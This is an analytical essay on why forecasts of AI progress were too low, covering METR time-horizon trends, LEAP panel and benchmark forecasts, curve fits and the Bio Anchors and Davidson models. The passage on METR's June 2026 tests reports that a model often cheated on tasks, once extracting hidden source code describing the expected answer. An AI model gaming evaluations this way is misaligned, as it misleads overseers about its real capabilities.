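Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would find for any model by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the baseline as 1.5 hours and the median expert forecast as 3.4 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already 91% of the median expert forecast for the end of the year. Anthropic had announced the model before the survey began.

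The baseline was therefore too low by a factor of 2.07, or slightly more than one doubling. Panelists who answered in April couldn't have looked up the right figure, because METR had not published it. But they could have known that Anthropic had a stronger model than any on METR's chart, and they could have started from a higher level.

| Group | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Implied doubling time | Same rate from 3.1 hours | Median year for an 8-hour horizon |
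|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | 7.0 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | 7.2 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | 6.2 hours | 2037 |

The experts' implied doubling time of about seven months matches METR's original estimate of the long-run trend, but faster estimates were available before the survey opened. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, had calculated from METR's revised data that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. But the post also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer raise spending on reinforcement learning so quickly. A panelist who expected that slowdown could have read the same data and still chosen seven months.

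METR's record 80% time horizon had also risen unevenly. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gave METR's 80% figure for GPT-5 as 25 minutes, up from an earlier best of 20. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported 27 minutes for Opus 4.5, so the 80% record barely rose over several months, although the 50% horizon more than doubled. The 80% record then more than tripled by April, reaching the survey's baseline of 1.5 hours. The average doubling time from GPT-5 to that baseline was about four and a half months, though METR changed its task set in between.

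Doubts about METR's absolute figures have little effect on the level error. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts at the tasks would raise the estimated horizons by 28% to 47%. This kind of correction would raise both the 1.5-hour and the 3.1-hour figures, leaving their ratio about the same.

### Eight hours by 2030?

The panel's longer forecasts imply slower progress after 2026. Experts expected a horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and gave an 8-hour horizon an even chance of arriving by 2030. That increase is 1.23 doublings. Over three to four years, each doubling would take 29 to 39 months, at least four times as long as the same experts' median forecast implied for 2026. The public's medians imply that each doubling after 2026 would take more than seven years.

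If the experts had extended the pace they forecast for 2026, their forecast for the 8-hour horizon would have moved up to September 2027. Correcting the outdated baseline as well would have moved it up about seven more months, to early 2027. For this milestone, the assumption that progress would slow sharply mattered much more than the wrong baseline.

Some of the inconsistency may come from combining many people's answers. The expert with the median forecast for 2026 may not be the one with the median date. Someone might also expect steady progress but think a long stall is possible, which can make the median date years later while barely changing the forecast for December. In the surveys of AI researchers, forecasts of dates and forecasts of probabilities differed in a similar way, and the wording alone doubled the predicted wait.

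### How much of the time-horizon miss was the rate?

After Claude Mythos Preview, METR had trouble measuring the capability level of new models. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do. The results were consistent with progress roughly on trend. Later that month, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. METR detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

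Kinniment and colleagues published new estimates in their November update. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that leading models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this task length was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's headline figures are normally for 50% success, so they still need to be converted before they can be used to answer the LEAP question.

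If the 50% horizon was 40 hours in November, the 80% horizon was probably between 4 and 10 hours. In Kwa and colleagues' original study, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which gives about 7 to 10 hours. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was almost eleven times shorter, which would give 3.7 hours. The 80% horizon can also be extrapolated from its own trend, which METR says is very similar to the 50% trend. If it doubled every 3.6 months from 3.1 hours in April, it would reach 15.6 hours by the end of December.

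The table splits the experts' miss for each of these possibilities, in doublings.

| Best 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Level error | Rate error | Total miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 hours | +1.05 | −0.93 | +0.12 |
| 7 hours | +1.05 | −0.01 | +1.04 |
| 10 hours | +1.05 | +0.51 | +1.56 |
| 15.6 hours | +1.05 | +1.15 | +2.20 |

The experts underestimated the rate of progress only if the final figure is above 7 hours, and that error is larger than the one from their outdated baseline only if the figure is above about 14.5 hours. The baseline therefore probably caused most of the error in their forecast for 2026. The estimates in the table are rough because METR's November tasks differ from those behind the 1.5-hour and 3.1-hour figures, and "about a work week" is imprecise.

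### Hard coding problems

Another LEAP forecast went out of date even faster. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, panelists predicted the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the experts' median forecasts as 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released before the end of 2025, scored 33%, about five years earlier than the experts had forecast.

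A reader of that report pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. When the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one (6.7%). GPT-5.2 later solved five. In log-odds, the experts expected a gain of 0.82 over about a year, but the actual gain was 1.95 in at most six weeks.

If the experts were wrong only about the rate of progress, then progress in those weeks was more than 20 times as fast as they expected. More likely, OpenAI already had a model close to this level when many of them answered, so most of their error was about the starting level. The experts could not have tested that model.

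Chance could also explain some of the error. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, and the four leading models had each solved one. Together they had solved three different problems, or 20% of the test, which is more than the experts forecast for a year later. This combined score overstates what any one model could do reliably, but the individual scores may have understated it. If the best model's real success rate was closer to 20% than to 7%, the error in the starting level accounts for the whole miss.

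### Todd's scores for himself and others

Benjamin Todd, whose review of 18 months of forecasts found that almost everyone had expected too little, was also a LEAP panelist. He scored five of his own formal forecasts. Three outcomes were within his range or on track to be, but he was much too low on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro. He had predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro for the end of 2026, well above the average for any group on the panel. By his count, the record was already 53% at the end of 2025. That would be eight of 15 problems, so it may be a stronger result on the same test that GPT-5.2 took, although the benchmark's problems change over time.

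Todd predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026. Most panelists expected less, and only 23% of the experts thought AI would master the benchmark by the end of 2030. The record score was already about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Most of Todd's error on FrontierMath came from misjudging the rate of progress. He joined the panel in August 2025, when the record can't have been higher than the 40.7% reached by December. Even if the record was already 40.7% and Todd started from Epoch AI's 18.7% for o3, his mistaken starting level would explain only 31% of the gap between his forecast and the September result.

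Todd blames two mistakes about the rate of progress. Progress had recently sped up in early 2025, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. For time horizons, averaging a seven-month and a four-month doubling rate would have produced a forecast that was too low by a factor of about 2.2 after 21 months, even with a perfect starting level.

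His second mistake was to think in percentage points. He hadn't fully appreciated that on a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, those gains are 0.71 and 0.81, while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.20. Someone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% and expects another two points will greatly underestimate later scores.

Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. He predicted that the 80% time horizon would be 6 hours at the end of 2026, about twice the panel's medians, and in October he thought this was on track. If he started from the survey's 1.5 hours, he assumed a doubling time of 4.2 months, close to the faster trend. If he started from Claude Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours, he assumed 8.8 months, slower than the experts' rate. So his forecast could prove accurate either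 because he estimated the rate better than the panel or because he knew the current level.

His results for other groups are harder to split into errors about the starting level and errors about the rate of progress. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies had passed $100 billion in July. Most panelists expected AI to assist with about 4% of work at the end of 2025, in effect forecasting no change from the panel's baseline of 4.1%, which dated from November 2024 and was already months old when they made the forecast. The outcome was 5.7%.

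Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that readers could have made good forecasts by assuming that whatever the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months. By that rule, progress was between a third as fast as the leaders predicted and just as fast. They rarely published a starting figure, so there is no way to tell whether they overrated their current systems or the speed of improvement.

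Todd's conclusion that almost everyone's forecasts were too low is less true of the AI Digest respondents. Their benchmark forecasts for 2025 were only slightly too low overall, and too high on SWE-bench. The respondents were already unusually optimistic about AI, and two-thirds of them answered after seeing o3's results. Todd also focuses on measures that moved quickly. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

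Some of Cotra's forecasts for 2026 were also too low, but her results depend partly on what counts as reaching a milestone. In January, she predicted that AI would be unable to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. In *hurtling through 2026*, she scored ten of her predictions five months early and wrote that she had first decided this one had clearly failed, then found the case more ambiguous. By March, her forecast of a 24-hour time horizon looked much too low, though she warned that the 95% confidence interval for the model that changed her mind ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

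### Faster progress in 2026

An up-to-date baseline would not have been enough to forecast AI progress in mathematics in 2026. On FrontierMath, the log-odds of success rose by 1.09 during 2025 and by 3.13 in the first nine months of 2026, nearly four times the rate. A forecaster who knew the record at the end of 2025 and assumed that progress would continue at that year's rate would have predicted about 61% for September, but the record that month was 94%. Small differences in scores near 100% have a large effect on log-odds, but even a score of 90% would have meant progress three times as fast as in 2025.

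METR found a smaller acceleration in its assessment of Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. If the twofold estimate is right, forecasters who had measured the 2025 rate correctly would still have expected only about half of the progress that followed.

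## Why did extrapolating past trends miss?

Extrapolations of AI's past progress were too low mainly because progress sped up in 2024, and a line fitted to several past years averages the new pace with the old one. The best-known case is the time-horizon trend that METR published in March 2025. Extending METR's headline rate gave forecasts that were too low by a factor of about two for the end of 2025 and about six for November 2026. METR had also reported a faster recent rate, which would have given much better forecasts for both dates.

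### How METR fits its trend

METR's first study used 170 tasks: 66 single steps of software work that take a person 30 seconds or less, 97 longer tasks of up to about 30 hours, and seven machine learning projects of eight hours each. METR used more than 800 timed attempts by people, totaling 2,529 hours. It measured a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average.

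The falling curve that METR fits to each agent's results links the probability of success, p, to the time t that a task takes people:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

More capable agents have a higher α, and β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power α/β. For example, an agent with α = 3.6 and β = 0.6 has a horizon of 2⁶, or 64 minutes. Setting p to 80% gives about 13 minutes, a fifth as long, which is close to the ratio METR found for real models. Similar tasks each get less weight, because an agent that can construct a small crossword puzzle can often construct a slightly larger one.

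Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. Fithian points out that METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the exponential growth is a finding from the data rather than an assumption of the method.

From 2019 to early 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months. When METR left out the shortest tasks and the models from before 2023, the rate stayed within 11% of the original. The seven models from 2024 and early 2025 suggested a faster doubling time of about four months, but METR had little confidence in a trend based on so few.

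### Extending both rates

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most capable model in the March 2025 study, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Anthropic released it on February 24, and the table extends both rates from that date and horizon. The November 2026 figure is the "work week" described in the previous section, taken as 40 hours.

| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Best measured horizon |
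|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 2.3 hours | 4.9 hours | 4.8 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Early February 2026 | 2.6 hours | 6.0 hours | about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| November 2026 | 6.7 hours | 32 hours | about 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra and others) |

The forecast that assumed a doubling every four months was almost exactly right for the end of 2025 and only a third of a doubling too low for November 2026, although METR had changed its tasks by then. The forecast that assumed a doubling every seven months was 1.1 doublings too low for the end of 2025 and 2.6 too low for November 2026. If the true starting level was 50 minutes, these errors came entirely from the rate.

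METR extended its fitted line instead of starting from the latest model, but this made little difference. Its central date for a one-month horizon was mid-2029, which implies that the line was at 50 to 60 minutes in late February 2025.

A stronger model, o3, did already exist. OpenAI had announced it in December 2024, and METR measured its horizon at 110 minutes when it came out in April. Counting o3 as the true starting level adds a level error of 1.1 doublings. That would explain the whole miss at the end of 2025, and horizons would have doubled about every seven months from that level, as METR said. By November 2026 the level error would explain only 44% of the miss, because the rate error kept growing.

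This second split probably attributes too much of the error to the starting level. It counts an unreleased model at the start of the period but only released ones at the end, when the labs presumably also had better unreleased models. The o3 that OpenAI announced in December may also have differed from the version METR tested in April.

In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin places the change in mid-2024, with a doubling every seven months before then and every four months since. Some forecasters were slow to adopt the faster rate. The LEAP experts' median forecast in spring 2026 still implied a doubling about every seven months.

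### Why METR thought the dates were safe

METR argues that even a tenfold error in its absolute measurements would move a forecast date by only about two years. Faster progress strengthens this argument, because with a four-month doubling time the same error would move the date by 13 months.

But the argument applies only to forecasts of dates. A forecast of the horizon on a given day would still be wrong by a factor of ten. The argument also assumes that the rate is right, and a wrong rate can move the date just as far.

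METR was much less sure of the rate than of this argument. Its March 2025 summary put the trend at one to four doublings a year, which would have put the best horizon in November 2026 anywhere from under 3 hours to more than 100 hours. The study itself gave a narrower range, with an 80% confidence interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030 for when models would reach a one-month horizon. METR got that interval by randomly perturbing its data 10,000 times. It covers noise in the tasks, the attempts and the choice of models, but not future changes in the trend or doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, which METR said made up most of its uncertainty.

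METR's study projected from the 2024–2025 trend alone that horizons would reach one month in 2027 or even late 2026. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from 40 hours, they will reach one month around the middle of 2027. METR's main interval would then have missed by about a year, and the projection from the 2024–2025 trend, which METR trusted less, would have been right.

### A new set of tasks

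In January 2026 METR revised its tasks. As METR (2026) explained in its February progress report, most of the tasks behind the first estimates had taken contractors eight hours or less, and the best models were getting close to that limit. The new version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. METR added longer tasks, removed some flawed ones and recalculated the horizons of older models.

The revision raised both the starting level and the rate. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon went from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A forecaster who extended the old figures for a year would have predicted a horizon of 22 hours, while extending the new ones gives 37 hours. The higher starting level accounts for 20% of the difference between the two forecasts, measured in doublings, and the faster rate accounts for 80%.

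No AI system had changed, so a forecaster who had used 165 days would appear to have misjudged the rate of progress when the error was really in the measurement. A forecast can be scored fairly only if the baseline and the outcome come from the same version of the tasks, as Cole found with preliminary and revised GNP figures. Even matching the version number isn't quite enough, because on March 3, 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its estimates.

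Both versions also depend on how accurate METR's human completion times are. According to Fithian, 29% of the times in the new set are experts' estimates, because METR couldn't get valid timings from people attempting the tasks.

### Cotra's 24-hour forecast

On January 14, about two weeks before METR's revision, Ajeya Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026. Reaching that from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes implies a doubling every five months.

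Her uncertainty range closely matched the two METR trends, whether or not she intended it. On Planned Obsolescence, she gave 15 hours as her 20th percentile and about 40 hours as her 80th. Reaching 15 hours would have required a doubling every 7.0 months, and reaching 40 hours would have required one every 3.8 months.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the 12-hour horizon, on February 5. Cotra's forecast had implied a horizon of about 5.3 hours for that date, which is the bottom of METR's confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of the interval was almost three times her forecast for December. Three explanations of the result lead to very different forecasts.

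| Explanation of the February result | Implied best horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Measurement error, with a true horizon of 5.3 hours | 24 hours |
| A one-off jump to 12 hours, then a doubling every five months as before | 54 hours |
| A new rate, with the pace since Opus 4.5 continuing all year | 450 to 750 hours |

The last row is a range because it depends on whether the old or revised figure is used for Opus 4.5. A straight line fits any two points, so a single new result can't show whether the line has become steeper or only moved up. Distinguishing the two takes at least one more measurement, and several if each is as uncertain as this one.

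Other evidence made pure measurement error unlikely. METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours. Cotra's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, in Planned Obsolescence, reported that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The two Claude models also attempted many of the same tasks. If METR has misjudged how long a task takes people, the error shifts both models' horizons in the same direction, so the gap between them is more certain than either figure.

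Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours by the end of the year. Reaching that from 12 hours in February would require doubling at least every three and a half months, a pace between the jump and the new rate in the table. She doubted that METR could build enough long tasks to check the guess.

She also questioned whether doublings would stay equally hard. A team can split a month-long project into smaller pieces, which usually isn't possible with a one-hour debugging job. If AI agents can split up work the same way, an agent that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might manage much longer projects without being much more capable. The horizon would then rise sharply, and appear to break from the trend, even if the underlying progress stayed steady.

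### What later measurements showed

By May 2026, the best models had reached the 16-hour limit above which METR considers its figures unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

METR's June result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if those attempts were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Cotra's original path gives about 10 hours for that date, and continuing the pace between the two Claude models gives 57 to 70 hours. How METR scored cheating could therefore determine whether the trend seemed to have changed. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

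Leaving out the unreliable results creates a different problem, because it can make recent progress look slower than it was. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, follows METR's rule of fitting the trend only to models with horizons of 16 hours or less. Near that limit, the rule drops models that scored high by luck and keeps those that scored low.

By November METR had longer tasks, and the best horizon was about 40 hours. For late November, the measurement-error explanation implies 20 hours, a one-off jump implies 46, and a new rate of doubling every two months implies at least 300. The 40-hour result therefore rules out the two-month doubling, at least on tasks like METR's, and also the idea that nothing unusual had happened.

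The one-off jump fits well, but so does a steady doubling every four months from Opus 4.5's revised figure, which gives 43 hours in November 2026. On that trend, Opus 4.6's horizon would be about 8 hours, well inside its confidence interval. METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months favors the steadily faster trend. The choice matters more for later forecasts: starting from 40 hours in November 2026, doubling every five months gives about 250 hours at the end of 2027, while doubling every four months gives about 390.

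Cotra's forecast was about one doubling too low by November. Based on public models, almost all of that error came from the rate of progress, since METR's revision raised her starting figure by only 0.15 doublings. But Opus 4.6 came out 22 days after her forecast, and Anthropic probably had some version of it when she wrote. If the true level that day was already Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon, her starting figure was 1.3 doublings too low. That is more than her total error, so progress after that day would have been slightly slower than she assumed.

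Her public baseline may also have been out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but METR didn't add it to the chart until February 4.

How much the forecast underestimated AI capabilities also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software work that is easy to check and needs few new ideas. A forecast that was one doubling too low on METR's tasks would be many doublings too low on those.

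### The speed-up in 2024

Time horizons alone are weak evidence of a trend break, because there are few models and the tasks have changed. Epoch AI looked for a break in a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from about 40 benchmarks into a single score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the older rate is less certain than the newer one. In the same analysis, it also found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

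Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on the index, METR's time horizon, a set of mathematics benchmarks and WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems. It fitted each kind of curve to the early part of each data set and measured how well it predicted later results, mainly up to six months ahead.

On every measure except WeirdML, the best predictions came from two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, work through a problem at length before they answer. Their line started higher and was two to three times as steep, so capabilities jumped and began improving faster at about the same time. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the results nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

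In a newer fit, Epoch AI estimates progress at 6 index points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. A forecaster who started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 in June 2024 and assumed 6 points a year would have predicted 142 for June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, 20.5 points higher. About a quarter of that miss came from a jump when o1-mini, the first reasoning model to set a record, scored about 5 points above the old trend. The rest came from the faster progress that followed.

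In June 2024 the jump and the steeper line were both still to come, so missing either counts as rate error. By October a forecaster could have included the jump in the starting level, but the steeper line was much harder to see. When METR published its trend in March 2025, only two models on the reasoning line, o1-mini and o1, had set records. Epoch AI's first analysis used data up to December 2025, 20 months after the break it found.

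WeirdML showed no speed-up. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions companies have not focused on in training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real speed-up could be hard to detect. The measures that showed a speed-up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train models on the results. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

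The index and the time horizon may not confirm each other, since both depend on the kinds of tests that companies try to do well on. The size of a point on the index also depends on the statistical model behind it, much as with IQ. For time horizons, Fithian's analysis suggests that the units understate the speed-up. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. The record horizon rose through most of that range between GPT-4, which had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It then doubled even faster, although each doubling had become harder.

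Cotra's January forecasts show how much an extrapolation depends on the period it is based on. She extended the index's recent pace of 15.5 points a year, predicting a rise from 154 to 169 by the end of 2026. The June record was only two or three points above that path, within the margin of error for a single model. For the time horizon, she relied mostly on the average rate since 2019, and that forecast proved too low within weeks.

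### Is progress already flattening out?

Some researchers drew the opposite conclusion from the same METR data. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that a sigmoid fits it at least as well as an exponential. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off:

horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

Here σ rises from 0 to 1, so γ is the ceiling. The curve is steepest and almost straight around its inflection point, where it reaches half of γ. Ge and colleagues fitted the curve to 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found an inflection point on June 6, 2025. By this fit, growth had been roughly linear since late 2024 and would soon slow.

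Their curve fit the data much better than METR's exponential, with a typical error of about 5 minutes rather than 18. But Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They tested the curve on the same data they had fitted it to, and it has an extra parameter. They also minimized errors in minutes, while METR minimizes errors in the logarithm. A 20% error for a two-hour model therefore counts far more in their fit than a 20% error for a two-minute one, so a few recent models largely determine the curve's shape.

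METR had pointed out that sigmoid fits are hard to trust because the lower half of the curve looks much like an exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to wildly different estimates of the ceiling.

Later models are a fairer test. In early June 2025 the best horizon was about two hours, between o3's 110 minutes and GPT-5's 137. A sigmoid with its inflection point at that date levels off at about four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the data, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, which is above that ceiling. METR had published the result before the paper came out in February 2026. By November of that year the best horizon was about ten times the ceiling.

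Linear extrapolation also gives forecasts that are too low. A straight line through the time horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 rises by 16 minutes a month. It reaches just under 4 hours in February 2026 and 6.5 hours in November, compared with measured horizons of about 12 and 40 hours.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which a system's ability is the product of its basic ability and its reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. They estimated that basic ability had passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. The model stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026, when a time horizon that started at 50 minutes and doubled every seven months would reach about four hours. Opus 4.6 had reached three times that five months earlier, so the model underestimated progress well before the slowdown it predicted.

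Epoch AI's index is a useful check because it doesn't depend on METR's long tasks, which are scarce. The highest score on the index rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, a rate of 15 points a year, with no sign of slowing. No model released in the next eight weeks beat that score, but o1's record had stood for more than three months in early 2025 before progress continued.

One part of the argument still holds despite these results. Ge and colleagues proved that when several technologies multiply each other's effects and each follows its own sigmoid, the total can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last of them passes its inflection point, and then it levels off. A trend can therefore stay exponential for a long time even if every technology behind it eventually stops improving. On this view, extending METR's line assumes that new sources of improvement will keep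 arriving before the existing ones level off, and we can't tell from the past trend whether they will.

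## Which inputs were wrong in forecasts built on explicit models?

The two best-known models of AI progress, Ajeya Cotra's from 2020 and Tom Davidson's from 2023, assumed that algorithms would improve much more slowly than they did. They may also have overestimated how far AI had to advance to reach the capabilities they forecast. AI 2027, a scenario from 2025, overestimated some rates of progress and at least one starting level.

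Explicit models are the best evidence for separating errors in the starting level from errors in the rate, because their builders write down both, along with the capability level being forecast. A reader can correct one input, keep the others fixed and see how much the forecast date changes. This method can mislead, because a builder who adjusts uncertain inputs until the date looks sensible can end up with errors that offset each other. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) warned that many of her inputs "aren't pinned down well".

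### Moravec's computers arrived on time

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, built an early model of this kind for his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Its two inputs were the computing power of the human brain and the falling cost of computing. Moravec estimated the brain's power at 10 trillion operations a second by scaling up from the computation done by the retina. He expected falling costs to bring that much power to a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and to a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, takes 2010 as Moravec's date for human-level AI, though other readers think he meant a range from 2010 to 2030.

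The hardware arrived earlier than forecast. Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) reports that Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Apple computers into a machine that passed 10 trillion operations a second and cost about $6 million. Human-level AI didn't follow by 2010, so on Yudkowsky's reading the wrong input was the assumed threshold for reaching it. A machine as fast as a brain wasn't enough, because someone also had to find the right program to run on it.

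Moravec kept raising his estimate of the brain's computing power, from 1 trillion operations a second in the 1970s to 10 trillion in the 1980s and 100 trillion in the 1990s. He had found that transistors became 100 times cheaper every decade, and at that pace each tenfold increase delays the forecast date by only five years.

### How Cotra's model worked

Cotra's model, known as Bio Anchors, added a term for better algorithms. It also counted the computation needed to train an AI system, while Moravec had counted the computation needed to run one. Cotra used it to estimate when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one that, with many copies running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

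As Epoch AI explains, Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Nobody had trained such a model, so she took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing one. That question has several reasonable answers, and she used six, which she called biological anchors.

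| Anchor | What it counts | Typical requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
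| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after days to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six were far too low.

The neural network anchors need some explanation. They assume that a transformative model runs on about as much computation per second as a brain. The total then depends on how much experience the model needs, which depends in turn on how long it takes to find out whether a small change has made the model better or worse. For guessing the next word, that is almost immediate. For running a company, it might take years. Cotra called this the effective horizon length and considered it her largest source of uncertainty. (It is a different quantity from the time horizon that METR measures.)

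Next she projected how much effective compute a developer could afford each year. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. After 2025, she assumed that spending would double every two years, the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years. Together, these trends multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year. She expected faster growth before 2025, while companies were scaling up, and she capped spending on one training run at 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

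Finally, she calculated the probability, for each year, that the affordable computation would exceed the requirement. It was 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a review on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten.

The starting level was easy to estimate because GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, was known to have taken about 10²³ FLOP to train. Any large error therefore had to come from the growth rates or the compute requirement.

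### Davidson's feedback loop

Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, kept Cotra's basic structure but let AI speed up its own development. Davidson defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. A task counts as one AI can readily do if organizations would find it profitable to hand it over to AI and could make the necessary changes within a year.

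In Davidson's model, more effective compute lets AI automate a larger share of tasks, weighted by their economic value. Automation then speeds up research on chips and algorithms, which produces more effective compute and further automation. Investment also jumps once companies and governments realize how much advanced AI could earn. Davidson's central estimate was that effective compute must grow a hundredfold for AI to go from automating 1% of tasks to 20%, and another 10,000-fold to reach 100%. He expected the move from 20% to 100% to take about three years, according to Astral Codex Ten.

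Adding the feedback loop moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043, according to Alexander's 2026 retrospective on both models, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten). He thinks even 2043 now looks too late.

### The weak input was algorithmic progress

In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in these models with data that Epoch AI had since collected. Astral Codex Ten gives the results as yearly multiples.

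| Yearly growth | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in the largest training runs | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute (the product) | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The 2.8 in the table follows from the other two assumed figures. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and on the price of computation, so they largely foresaw the boom in data centers. They did not account for companies also running each training job for longer.

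Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition. The study retrained six leading image classifiers, stopping each when it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a system from 2012. By 2019, reaching that accuracy took 44 times less computation than AlexNet had needed. The computation required had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 1.7 times a year.

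She then lowered the figure because the researchers behind such results could work directly on a narrow task with a clear score, whereas nobody could yet measure progress toward a transformative model. Such a model might also need advances in several areas at once, such as language, vision and movement. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment accounts for about 30% of her error about algorithms, and the study itself accounts for the other 70%. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the large reductions in compute for it.

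Cotra had acknowledged that she spent less time on this component than on any of the model's other three main components.

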